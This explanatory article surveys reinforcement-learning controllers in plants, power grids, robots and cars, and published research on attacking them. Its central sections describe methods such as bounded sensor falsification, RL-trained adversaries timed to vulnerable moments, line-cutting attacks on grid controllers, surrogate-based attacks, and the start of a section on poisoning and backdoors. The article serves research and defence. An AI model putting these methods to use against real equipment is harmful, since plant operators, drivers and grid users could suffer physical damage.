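# Security threats to reinforcement learning in cyber-physical systems and the debate over publishing attack methods

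## What are learned controllers, and where do they run today?

A learned controller is a program that operates physical equipment using a rule it learned through trial and error. The training method, reinforcement learning (RL), gives the program a reward based on the results of its actions and adjusts it until it chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time. Engineers have applied RL to distillation columns, walking robots, electricity networks and cars. These are all cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery that computers control through sensors, which take measurements, and actuators, which move valves, switches, motors or brakes.

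A learned controller is a program that chooses actions from measurements, using a rule it learned in training. An attacker can make it go wrong by falsifying the measurements or tampering with the training. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks, and they disagree about how much of each to publish. The stakes depend partly on what learned controllers do now, which varies considerably between industries. A few chemical and gas plants let them control valves directly. Most of those built for power grids have run only in simulators or as advisory tools for control-room operators.

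### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Voltage control is an example of the training loop. Every point of an electricity network has a nominal voltage, and the equipment there tolerates only small departures from it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, trained controllers to correct such departures. At each step the controller receives an observation, the set of measurements available to it, and picks an action, such as a new voltage setting for a generator. A simulator computes the grid's response, and a formula turns the outcome into a single number, the reward. Shi and colleagues gave a positive reward when every voltage lay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, a negative reward when some voltage fell outside that band but all stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, and a heavy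 penalty for anything worse. The controller then receives a new observation from the changed grid, and the loop repeats.

The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it over thousands of attempts to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

An action that looks good now may cause trouble an hour later, so RL does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, a sum of all the rewards to come in which distant ones count for less. If r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second and so on, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, the discounted return is

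r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) define the goal of training in *MARL2GRID-TR*, a set of simulated grid-control tasks, as the highest expected value of this sum, meaning its average over all possible chance events. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. For a grid controller that acts every five minutes, 100 steps is a little over eight hours. Shi and colleagues instead rated each training run by its average reward.

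Designers tell the controller what they want almost entirely through the reward, and small changes to the reward change how the controller behaves. Shi and colleagues let a controller adjust 17 tap-changing transformers, which raise or lower voltage in steps. When the reward ignored the effort of adjusting them, the controller moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. When the researchers added a bonus for each transformer left alone, it made fewer adjustments. Anyone else who could alter the reward during training could change the controller's behaviour in the same way.

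A controller makes many mistakes while it learns, so it is trained in a simulator. Shi and colleagues trained one in only about 25 minutes on a standard computer, for a synthetic grid of 200 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads connect. The finished policy then runs on the real equipment, often without learning any further, and how well it performs there depends on how closely the simulator resembled the plant. To test this, Shi and colleagues trained controllers on grid models with deliberate errors of up to 20 per cent either way in the electrical properties of every line, then ran them on the accurate model. The controllers still came close to the best possible score. This suggests that controllers can tolerate wrong numbers in a model, but the accurate model was itself a simulation, and the test did not cover simulators that lack a whole class of events. The simulator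 behind *MARL2GRID-TR*, for example, omits fast electrical transients and the detailed behaviour of protective equipment.

### How a learned policy differs from a conventional controller

Most industrial control loops run on something far simpler. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller compares a measurement with a target and calculates its correction u from the difference e between them:

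u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

The correction grows with the size of the current error, how long the error has lasted, and how fast it is changing. An engineer can read the three constants and, if the process is roughly linear, calculate beforehand whether the loop will settle or swing back and forth. Where several variables affect one another, plants often add advanced process control (APC), which typically uses a mathematical model of the process to plan several moves ahead.

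A learned policy is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical weights, none of which has a meaning that an engineer could check on its own. The policy can take in dozens of measurements and balance conflicting goals without anyone having to specify the right response to each situation. But engineers' confidence in it depends mainly on testing, and tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try.

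False readings also mislead a PID loop, but an engineer can calculate from its formula how far a given error in the reading will move the valve. For a neural network, finding this out may take a long computer search, and the result can change from one operating condition to the next.

### Why mistakes in physical systems last

Restarting a crashed program returns it to a known condition, but it does not repair a burnt-out transformer winding or a robot that has fallen down a stairwell. Switching off a controller does not always end the danger either, because heat, pressure and momentum persist after it stops issuing commands. For example, a walking robot falls over if it loses its controller mid-stride.

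The simulated grids of Marchesini and colleagues reproduce some of this. A transmission line that stays overloaded for more than three consecutive steps disconnects automatically, and its power shifts to the remaining lines, which may then overload too. The disconnected line stays out of service for a fixed period, regardless of the controller's actions. The run ends if part of the grid is cut off or demand goes unmet. The researchers found that random actions early in training often led to states from which no later action could recover. They could reset the simulation, but the operator of a real grid would face a blackout.

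### Chemical and gas plants

The clearest example of a learned controller in industrial use runs a purification tower at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber producer. The tower is part of a process that distills butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from other hydrocarbons. Conventional control already ran much of the process, but operators still had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the tower's liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

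Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what replaced them. It reports a customer's success story, which the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura presented at a user conference held by Yokogawa, the company that supplied the controller and sponsored the article. Even so, the article is unusually specific about procedure.

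ENEOS and Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy in it. Engineers checked the policy's control actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process, and trained it further whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear. For the next six months, the policy could only recommend actions. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system, the network of computers that runs the plant. The policy gained direct control of the valves only after this period.

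According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what it could command, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Interlocks automatically block a move or shut equipment down when conditions become unsafe, whatever the controller is doing. Operators could also switch the policy off and return to conventional control.

The decisive trial ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The policy controlled the tower for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover and without any product outside specification. At their old pace, operators would have made more than 3,000 rounds of valve adjustments in that time. The trial resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS jointly announced that the plant would formally adopt the system. By then it had run for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures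 that varied by about 40°C, and had used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The same policy had stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had been in routine operation for more than four years with no problems traced to the model.

Both accounts come from companies with an interest in the result, and the 40 per cent saving is a comparison with hand-operated valves, not with the best conventional controller. The length of service is still evidence that a learned controller can cope with weather, varying raw material and maintenance. It does not show that one can withstand deliberate interference, which neither company reports having tested.

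Sakura also said that ENEOS did not want to use RL to replace PID or APC loops that already worked well, and looked instead for a task that still kept operators busy. That choice limits how far learned controllers are likely to spread through such a plant, and means they are used for tasks that had no good conventional automatic controller.

A larger installation followed in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several RL agents, each a policy in charge of part of the task, were directly controlling acid gas removal at oil company Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant. This process uses chemicals called amines to strip corrosive gases out of natural gas. The engineers again trained the agents in a simulator, handed over control in three phases and kept the existing control system's safety functions. Initial results showed that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and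 steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Unlike Yokkaichi, Fadhili has agents that work in coordination, which matters for security because a fault in one can change the conditions that the others face.

### Power grids

Grid operators have encouraged RL research for years, mainly by giving researchers problems to practise on. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched a competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the series as a response to the growing difficulty of keeping a grid secure as wind and solar power replace controllable power stations. *MARL2GRID-TR* builds on RTE's simulation software and divides each grid among several agents, much as real grids have several control zones.

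The results are uneven. On a grid of 14 substations, the best method for relieving congestion by switching lines and rearranging connections kept the grid running 79 per cent of the time on two years of test data, compared with 18 per cent for a controller that did nothing. When Marchesini and colleagues built explicit limits on power cuts or line overloads into the training, however, no method kept the grid running more than 19 per cent of the time. On a grid of 118 substations, the method that had done best on the small grid failed at the switching task altogether. Switching is hard partly because one substation can offer more than 65,000 possible actions, and partly because an action that relieves nearby lines can overload others far away. Adjusting the output of generators proved easier, and the best controller kept the large grid running 67 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per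 cent for doing nothing. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that agents trained on their benchmark are "not directly deployable in operational power grids".

The voltage study by Shi and colleagues reported much better results than *MARL2GRID-TR*. It is also more closely linked to operations, because most of the team works for ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid in the north-eastern United States. They used the operator's production model, simplified from about 21,000 buses to about 1,200. After training on 20 selected outages, the controller was tested on ten new ones across 5,000 scenarios and corrected the voltages in a single action each time. The task explains much of the difference in results, since voltages can be restored in one or a few actions, while a congested grid has to be kept running for weeks by switching. The controller was tested only on the model, not on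 the grid itself, and Shi and colleagues call practical deployment "nascent".

In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), a human corrected unsafe actions while the policy was learning, and voltage violations during training fell. But the count included the corrected actions, so it measured the safety of the human and the policy together. The paper notes that this does not show that the policy would be safe by itself, a caution that applies to many results of this sort.

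In European control rooms, AI mostly gives advice. The first such tools, including GridOptions at the transmission operator TenneT, remain in what *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* calls "the assistance mode", giving operators context and recommendations. *C2 - GridOptions Tool* explains that GridOptions finds its recommendations through a mathematical optimisation search, not RL. The German project *InnOpTEM* is developing multi-agent RL as one of four approaches to congestion, which it uses mainly for decision support for now. AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, has built RL agents for power grids and railways. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that the project tests its AI systems in simulated environments, where other programs imitate equipment failures and cyberattacks.

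Few AI systems act on a live grid, and it is not always obvious which of them use RL. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, put a tool called Optimizer Autopilot into full operation between January and May 2025. The tool forecasts the imbalance between supply and demand, then activates balancing energy from the cheapest suitable offers without waiting for a human operator. Swissgrid (2026) describes it as artificial intelligence but does not identify it as RL. The case shows that a national operator will let an automatic system make a routine decision under staff supervision, but it does not show whether RL is ready for that job.

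China has gone further with RL itself. Around 2020 engineers installed a prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu provincial grid. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports that the prototype exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes and could calculate an action in under 20 milliseconds. Its performance was tested in numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which are weaker evidence than a record of commands carried out on the grid.

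In a pilot in Xinchang County, Zhejiang province, an RL agent does seem to have sent commands to grid equipment. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), a surge in solar output on 12 June 2026 caused power to flow backwards through the local network. The RL-based dispatch agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five power lines were operating, which ended the reverse flow. Public reports of RL controlling grid equipment are rare, and this one comes from a state news agency writing about a state company. The article omits whether a person approved the commands and what limits applied to them, the details that made the ENEOS account useful.

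### Legged robots and road vehicles

RL suits walking unusually well because a simulator can run thousands of virtual robots at once, simulated falls do no damage, and the contact between a foot and uneven ground is hard to capture in hand-written rules. Makers of four-legged robots now sell machines whose walking software comes partly or wholly from this kind of training. Boston Dynamics, for example, added RL to the walking software of Spot, its commercial four-legged robot, in 2024. Spot's learned policy chooses settings for a conventional model-based controller, which still calculates the leg movements. In such robots, RL is generally used for gait and balance, while separate software handles the route and the emergency stop.

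RL's role in road vehicles is harder to determine. Automated driving systems rely heavily on neural networks, but these learn largely from recordings of human driving. Developers have used RL mostly as an additional stage of training in simulation, where the system can practice near-collisions and other events that recordings seldom contain. They publish some of this research but disclose little about how much of it is used in cars on the road. An attack that works in a simulator against a driving system trained only with RL may therefore target a kind of system that no company sells.

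### Where an attacker could intervene

An attacker can interfere at several points during training and in the loop from measurement to action. A threat model specifies which of these points the attacker can reach, and what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve.

| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The measurements, or the connection that carries them | The policy responds to a situation that does not exist |
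| Commands | The instructions on their way from controller to equipment | The equipment does something the policy did not choose |
| Actuators | The valve, switch or motor, or the device that drives it | A correct command has the wrong physical effect |
| Other agents | The behaviour of another vehicle, robot or controller nearby | The policy meets situations that its training did not cover |
| Training data and rewards | The records or scores from which the policy learns | The finished policy carries the fault with it |
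| Simulator | The model of the equipment in which the policy practises | The policy suits a machine that differs from the real one |

Commands and actuators are targets in any automated plant, with or without learning, and an attacker who can already order a valve to open has little reason to deceive a neural network. Learning matters more at the other points of attack. Falsified sensor readings threaten conventional controllers too, but a learned policy may react to a small falsification in ways that nobody worked out beforehand. An attacker can also exploit the policy's response to other agents without breaking into any system, by driving a car or steering a robot into its surroundings. Attackers can tamper with training data, rewards or the simulator months before the controller is switched on, and on a supplier's computers rather than the plant's.

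An attacker's access also affects how well the surrounding safeguards work. An interlock with its own sensor can still stop a policy that is acting on false readings, but if the two share a sensor, one falsified measurement may defeat both.

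## How can a trained controller be made to fail while it is running?

An attacker who arrives after training cannot shape the policy but can still interfere while it runs. Most research on such interference concerns observation attacks, in which the attacker changes the measurements the controller receives, within set limits, so that it acts wrongly.

### The formal model of an observation attack

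Let oₜ be the true observation at step t, written as a list of numbers, and let π be the policy. Under attack the policy receives a false list ôₜ and outputs the action aₜ = π(ôₜ). The false list must lie within a distance ε of the true one:

‖ôₜ − oₜ‖ ≤ ε

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) defines the attack in nearly these terms. If the distance is measured with the maximum norm, every reading may be wrong by up to ε at the same time. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares of the errors, so a large error in one reading leaves less room for errors in the others. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers commonly use the maximum norm for images and often prefer the Euclidean norm for physical measurements. Readings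 in different units, such as volts and degrees, must also be put on a common scale for a single ε to be meaningful.

Within that limit, the attacker chooses the false observations that make the policy's expected return as small as possible:

minimise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to ‖ôₜ − oₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step

The rewards in this sum depend on what the equipment actually does. When the policy acts on a false reading, the plant's next state depends on its true state and that action, so the next true reading reflects any harm done. A controller can therefore recover from a single false reading if the following ones are accurate.

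Without the limit ε, an attacker could report anything and so fool any controller, learned or not. The limit lets researchers measure how small an error is enough to cause failure. It also connects attacks with ordinary faults, because a policy that fails at an ε no larger than the normal error of its sensors could in principle fail with no attacker present.

Some studies also limit how often the attacker may interfere. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition Σxₜ ≤ Γ, where xₜ is 1 if the observation at step t is falsified and 0 otherwise, and Γ is the maximum number of falsified steps in one run.

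The attacker's knowledge of the policy matters as much as what they can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the policy's internal parameters to calculate which small error would change its action the most. In a black-box attack, the attacker has to work without them, using the policy's visible behaviour or a substitute trained to resemble it. White-box results show roughly the worst that could happen, but not how likely it is.

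### How steeply the policy responds

A small sensor error can change a policy's action greatly if the action depends steeply on the reading. Suppose a policy computes a single action u = kx from a single reading x, and the actuator accepts only values from −1 to 1. If the slope k is 0.5, a sensor error of 0.1 changes the action by 0.05, a fortieth of the actuator's range. If the slope is 20, the same error can change the action by 2, the whole range. This happens if the true reading is −0.05 but the sensor reports 0.05, which makes the action +1 instead of −1.

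The steep policy is not equally exposed everywhere. At a true reading of 0.5 it already commands the maximum of 1, and an error of 0.1 makes no difference. A neural network likewise has a different slope at each operating point. Mathematicians describe the steepest response anywhere with a Lipschitz constant L, which guarantees that

|π(ô) − π(o)| ≤ L‖ô − o‖

A small L therefore limits how much any single false observation can change the action. But it is a drawback in tasks that call for abrupt responses, such as braking hard when an obstacle appears.

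Real policies take in many readings, which helps the attacker. If a policy has 31 readings with a slope of 0.5 for each, and the attacker makes every reading wrong by 0.1 and chooses the direction of each error, the effects add up to 31 × 0.05 = 1.55, over three-quarters of the actuator's range. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is about 0.28. A controller can therefore pass many tests with random sensor noise and still change its output sharply in response to a particular combination of errors of the same size.

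### Why a sequence of small errors does more than one

If a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second has a heading sensor that is wrong by one degree, it will be only 2.6 centimetres off course after a tenth of a second. If the controller keeps steering by the false heading for ten seconds, the vehicle ends up 2.6 metres to one side, enough to leave its lane, even though the sensor error never grew. A vehicle that also measured its position in the lane would detect the drift and steer back, so an attacker would have to falsify that measurement too or attack at a moment when correction would come too late.

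An attacker can also use the early errors to bring the machine into a position where later ones do more harm. Zhang and colleagues criticise older attacks for treating each step independently. They start from a known bound on the difference in return between two policies, here the original policy and the same policy acting on false observations. Part of the bound is the average difference between the policies' action probabilities, multiplied by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ)². With γ at 0.99, this factor is 10,000. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound, but the bound shows how small differences in action can compound by changing which situations the controller meets next.

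The effect of an attack also depends on which sensor readings it alters. In a simulated navigation task, Zhang and colleagues limited two attacks on a four-wheeled robot to the same total error. One attack spread the error evenly over all the readings, and the robot wandered a little but still reached its goal. The other put most of the error on the readings of what lay ahead, which made the robot run into hazards and never reach the goal.

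Planning such a sequence by hand would be very hard, but the attacker can use RL to do it. While the victim's policy stays fixed, the policy and the machine together behave like one environment with stable rules, so a second policy can learn by trial and error which interference works best. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) make this argument for attacks on a controller's outputs in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and most of the strongest attacks on its inputs use the same idea. The attacker mainly needs computing time, a simulator of the machine, and either a working copy of the controller or a good substitute.

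### Lower reward is not the same as physical failure

In the formal model, the attacker minimises the return, but the return combines rewards for several goals. A driving policy may be rewarded for speed as well as for avoiding collisions, and a walking policy for following the requested speed, lifting its feet properly and limiting strain on its motors. An attacker can therefore reduce the return greatly without causing any damage.

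When Fan and colleagues designed an attack on a driving policy, they rewarded the attacker only for collisions, because an attacker rewarded for lowering the driver's score might simply learn to slow the car down.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one attacker to minimise a walking robot's score and others to make the robot fail. (This ETH Zurich robotics group is not the team behind the grid voltage study.) The first attacker never toppled the robot. A fall ended the run with a reward of zero, while bad walking kept adding penalties, so the attacker could lower the score more by keeping the robot upright and walking badly.

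An attack may change a controller's actions, lower its return or cause a physical failure, and success at one does not imply success at the next. Published success rates are hard to compare because they don't all measure the same one of these outcomes. An operator worried about safety should look for studies of attacks that aimed directly at physical failure, because a policy that keeps a good average score under attack may still make a short series of errors that wrecks the machine.

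### Attacks on commands, actions and surroundings

Many controllers follow outside commands, such as the speed and direction that an operator or route planner sets for a walking robot. An attacker who can alter these commands doesn't need to falsify any sensor. Each command may look like a reasonable request, but a sequence of them can make the robot fail, for example by requiring a sharp change of direction when the robot is least able to make one.

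An attack on actions alters the policy's output before it reaches the motors. Lee and colleagues point out that the policy still receives true measurements, so it can counteract the attack at the next step. In their simulations, a policy steered a simple robot towards a goal while an attacker added errors to its motor commands to send it somewhere else. The attacker did not know the policy's parameters. One version observed only the policy's actions and the distance to the attacker's own goal. With this version, the robot reached the attacker's goal an average of about 11 times per 1,000-step run and its proper goal less than once.

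With a simulated car, whose movements are more complicated, the margin was much smaller, at 5.5 arrivals against 4.7. Attackers that could also read the car's measurements did worse, perhaps because they had more to learn in the same training time. Results varied widely between training runs, so an attacker could not count on this method. Lee and colleagues also found that policies that often used the most extreme actions available were harder to divert.

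An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make another trained agent, the victim, fail. It may write false numbers into a sensor link, or it may need no access to the victim. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues trained such agents in two-player games between simulated humanoid robots. The adversaries reliably beat well-trained opponents, though their movements looked random and uncoordinated. They won by creating situations in which the opponent's policy worked badly, rather than by playing well. Protecting the victim's measurements from tampering would not stop this kind of attack, because the measurements are already accurate.

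### Early experiments, 2017 to 2020

Research on these attacks grew out of work on image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. Zhang and colleagues trace its development. In 2017 Huang and colleagues applied the same technique to policies that played Atari games from the screen image, and it sharply lowered the policies' scores. Lin and colleagues then showed that an attacker could do comparable harm by interfering only at the decisions that mattered most. By 2020 researchers had moved on to simulated machines with continuous movements, had begun to treat false observations and altered actions as separate threats, and had formalized the problem as a variant of the standard mathematics of RL.

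*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) classified more than 50 papers on attacks and defences. According to the survey, most of the ideas came from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and researchers had tried only some of the classifier ideas on RL. A drawback of borrowing from this work is that a classifier's answer is right or wrong at once, while the effect of a controller's wrong action depends on the machine and on what happens next.

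### A building's battery

An attack can change a controller's actions without causing much harm, as an experiment on energy use in buildings shows. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked policies that decided when to charge and discharge the battery of one simulated house. The policies received 31 readings from real data collected in California, including weather, electricity prices and the battery's charge. The attacker could rewrite the readings and, in the main tests, knew the policy's parameters.

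The researchers measured electricity consumption as a fraction of what the same building used without a smart controller. A policy that chose among 20 fixed charging levels brought consumption to 0.88. Attacks that only tried to make the policy choose a different level succeeded at about 99 per cent of steps, but consumption rose only to between 0.91 and 0.93, so the attacked controller still saved energy. In most cases the false readings pushed the policy to a neighbouring level, and the battery charged slightly more or less than it should have.

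A far more damaging attack used a second policy, trained to waste as much power as possible, to pick the worst action at every step. Consumption rose to 3.27. But forcing these specific actions required errors about ten times larger, with temperature readings several degrees off at every step, and the researchers judged the tampering to be obvious from the data.

The researchers designed their own attack to turn charging into discharging, and the reverse, without forcing an exact level. Against a policy that could choose any charging rate, it reversed the decision at 96 per cent of steps and raised consumption to 1.24, compared with 1.02 for an ordinary attack with the same error limit. For the policy with 20 fixed levels, consumption under the attack was only 0.96. In a comparison of two policies trained with the same algorithm, fixed levels reduced the effect of an attack by about three-quarters.

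The harm here is a higher electricity bill. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that threatening the grid would require many such victims at once or a very large consumer, such as an industrial park. They did not simulate either case.

### A walking robot

The best evidence from real hardware concerns ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. Shi and colleagues attacked a walking policy developed under the lead of Takahiro Miki, a member of their team. Its training had included random sensor noise and random pushes, and it rarely failed in the field. It had already controlled robots outdoors and in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition in caves and tunnels organised by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

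The attacker was a neural network trained by RL in simulation. At every step it received the same information as the walking policy, and it could act through up to three channels. It could shift the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, alter the requested speed by up to half a metre per second, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons (about the weight of 1.5 kilograms) to the feet. The researchers also limited how quickly each could change, so that the disturbances resembled real ones.

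The team applied the pushing forces only in simulation because they could not reproduce them accurately on the robot. The hardware test combined false orientation data with altered speed requests on flat ground. The real robot lost its balance as the simulated one had, and the researchers stopped the test just before it hit the floor. When they reduced the orientation error to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the robot. This agreement matters more than the fall because it suggests that the policy's limit in simulation was fairly close to its real one.

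Within these limits, attacking any two of the three channels together made the simulated robot fall, but attacking only one did not. An attacker would therefore need a good simulator and a great deal of access to the robot, enough to write to at least two separate parts of the system and read a stream of its internal measurements. However, similar errors can occur without an attacker. When Shi and colleagues compared the robot's own orientation estimate with a motion-capture system, they found natural errors of almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. They consider the risk of similar failures in ordinary operation "non-negligible". Natural errors would still have to follow a harmful sequence at the same time as unlucky speed requests, and the policy's good record suggests that this seldom happens.

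Further tests in simulation showed that the usual methods are poor at finding such weaknesses. Against a simpler walking policy, four standard push tests produced no falls in 1,000 trials. The trained attacker, limited to the same range of forces, toppled the robot every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot using a joystick, and only three succeeded. Against those three, the robot stayed up for 4 to 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds against the trained attacker.

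On simulated stairs, the attacker first turned the robot so that it stood badly on the edge, then made it fall. On flat ground, the attacker skipped the turn. Nobody had programmed this two-stage approach, and there would be no reason to include it in an attack planned one step at a time.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, still relies on this experiment for its numbers on learned walking. It also suggests, without measured results, that attacks timed to vulnerable moments in the robot's stride might need less force.

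### A left turn across traffic

Stickers that make a self-driving car's camera misread a road sign are a well-known attack on image recognition. The part of the car that decides when to brake may still be working perfectly. Fan and colleagues studied that part. They worked entirely in a traffic simulator, where their policy controlled a car's acceleration through a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. The policy received no images, only the car's speed and direction and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles.

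Researchers attacked four policies trained with different RL algorithms, one of which was designed for safe driving. The policies crashed in 0 to 20 per cent of 100 test runs without an attack and in 88 to 98 per cent under attack. The attacker falsified the observations at an average of two to three steps per run, out of a possible 30. Random attacks interfered at more than 20 steps and caused crashes in 38 to 76 per cent of runs.

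Timing explains much of this, because a left turn across traffic is dangerous for only a few seconds and a false reading then leaves no time for correction. An attacker that interfered at every step did about as well as the selective one but needed six to nine times as many false readings. In lighter traffic, with fewer cars to hit, the selective attack caused collisions in 64 to 84 per cent of runs. By contrast, *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), the thesis behind the building study, reports that choosing the moment made almost no difference to how often an attack changed the policy's action.

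Fan and colleagues call their attack black-box because they assume the attacker doesn't know the policy's parameters. But the two methods they use to produce the false readings calculate how the policy's output changes with its input, which normally requires the parameters or a close copy. The high collision rates are therefore better evidence of what a well-informed attacker could do than of what an outsider could. The simulated car also carried out whatever acceleration the policy chose, whereas a production car may have a separate emergency brake.

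*Sharpening the Spear* (2025) continues this line of work. When attacks are limited to a few moments, the attacker gets little practice and its training becomes unstable. The paper's method addresses this by having the attacker first learn from examples of successful attacks, and the paper reports higher collision rates and steadier training than with earlier methods. The results confirm that rare, well-timed interference is effective against RL driving policies, though the experiments are no closer to real cars on the road than earlier ones were.

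### Cutting lines on a simulated grid

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked the winning controllers from two of RTE's grid competitions by disconnecting power lines. The controllers still received accurate measurements of the damaged grid. The attacker could disconnect only about a sixth of the lines and had to wait 50 steps, a little over four hours of grid time, between attacks. The researchers also excluded lines whose loss would have caused an immediate blackout.

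Randomly disconnecting power lines was already very harmful. On a small grid of 14 buses, the winner of one competition scored 74 on a scale where 0 means doing nothing on an undisturbed grid and 100 means perfect operation. Random attacks cut its score to 19, a drop of 74 per cent, and losses in the other tests were even larger. These controllers had won their competitions but could not cope with losing a few lines, which can also happen because of storms and equipment faults.

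A trained attacker did more damage. On two larger grids derived from a standard 118-bus model, the two winning controllers lasted on average 35 and 7 steps before a blackout, compared with 738 and 864 without attacks. The attacks came at least 50 steps apart, so a single disconnection was usually enough to cause the blackout. The controller on the small grid lasted longer, at 160 steps, which was enough time for several attacks.

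The study compared learned controllers only with one another. Cutting a well-chosen power line would strain a grid under any form of control, so the figures don't separate weakness caused by learning from weakness in the grid itself. They show that a high competition score was a poor predictor of how a controller would behave when the grid was in trouble.

### Whether an attack on one controller works on another

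An attacker who lacks the victim's policy may be able to train an attack against a different policy and then use it on the victim, which researchers call transfer. Pan and colleagues tested this with three controllers on the same grid: the winner of a competition, built by a team at the South Korean university KAIST; the third-place entry, called NANYANG; and a weaker baseline called D3QN. The table gives the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout.

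| Attacker trained against | KAIST | NANYANG | D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The attacker trained against the strongest controller did serious damage to all three controllers. The attacker trained against D3QN did little damage to NANYANG, probably because almost any attack defeated D3QN, so the attacker had little reason to search for the most important lines. KAIST, the best controller in calm conditions, failed sooner than NANYANG when both faced the attacker trained against KAIST.

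Pan and colleagues infer that the attackers had learned which lines were critical, rather than the quirks of one program. They conclude that a grid operator cannot protect a controller just by keeping its code secret. This is convincing for attacks on lines, because all three controllers ran the same grid, so the same lines were critical for each. The result is weaker evidence about false sensor readings, which exploit the gradients of one neural network. Lee and colleagues expected their attacker, which had adapted to a single policy, to need retraining if the victim's policy changed much.

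In the building study, Broda-Milian and colleagues assumed an attacker who had only a record of the controller's past observations and actions. The attacker trained a neural network to imitate the controller, used the imitation to compute false readings, and fed them to the real controller. Consumption rose significantly, although the errors had to be larger than in a white-box attack to have a similar effect. According to Broda-Milian, random noise had to be about ten times as large to change the controller's actions equally often. An attacker therefore doesn't always need the controller's parameters, but does need a record of its behavior, which anyone able to alter its observations could probably collect.

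In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, part of the European AI4REALNET project, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) gave one published controller false readings of a simulated grid without changing the grid itself. They ran the controller on a 14-bus grid for 35 episodes of up to four weeks each and compared three sources of error, none of which had access to the policy's parameters.

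Random faults, such as missing or inaccurate measurements, mostly left the controller with more than 90 per cent of its normal reward, though it took many unnecessary actions. Errors of up to 10 per cent in every reading, calculated at each step to make the best action look less attractive, had even less effect. They changed fewer than two actions in every thousand steps, often to similar ones. An attacker trained by RL to choose when and how to attack was far more effective, reducing the controller's reward, survival time and reward per action to below 30 per cent of normal.

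The trained attacker could also replace up to three readings at a time with zero or a very large number, so this result does not by itself confirm that planning over a sequence matters more than the size of each error. Tjhay and colleagues do not report how much of the damage came from these crude falsifications, and a simple check for impossible values might have caught some of them. The study does show that small falsifications do not always bring down a learned grid controller, since this one withstood errors of up to 10 per cent in all its readings for weeks of simulated operation.

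## How can a controller be corrupted before it is ever switched on?

Someone who attacks a running controller needs access to the machine or its surroundings at that moment, and has to search for errors that the policy handles badly. An attacker who tampers with training can skip this search by choosing the fault in advance, and the operator then installs it along with the policy.

### Poisoning and backdoors

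Poisoning means tampering with the data, rewards or environment from which a policy learns. The simplest kind makes the finished policy perform worse. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this damage is often obvious immediately. For example, the advisory period at the Yokkaichi plant would probably have exposed a policy that performed badly in general.

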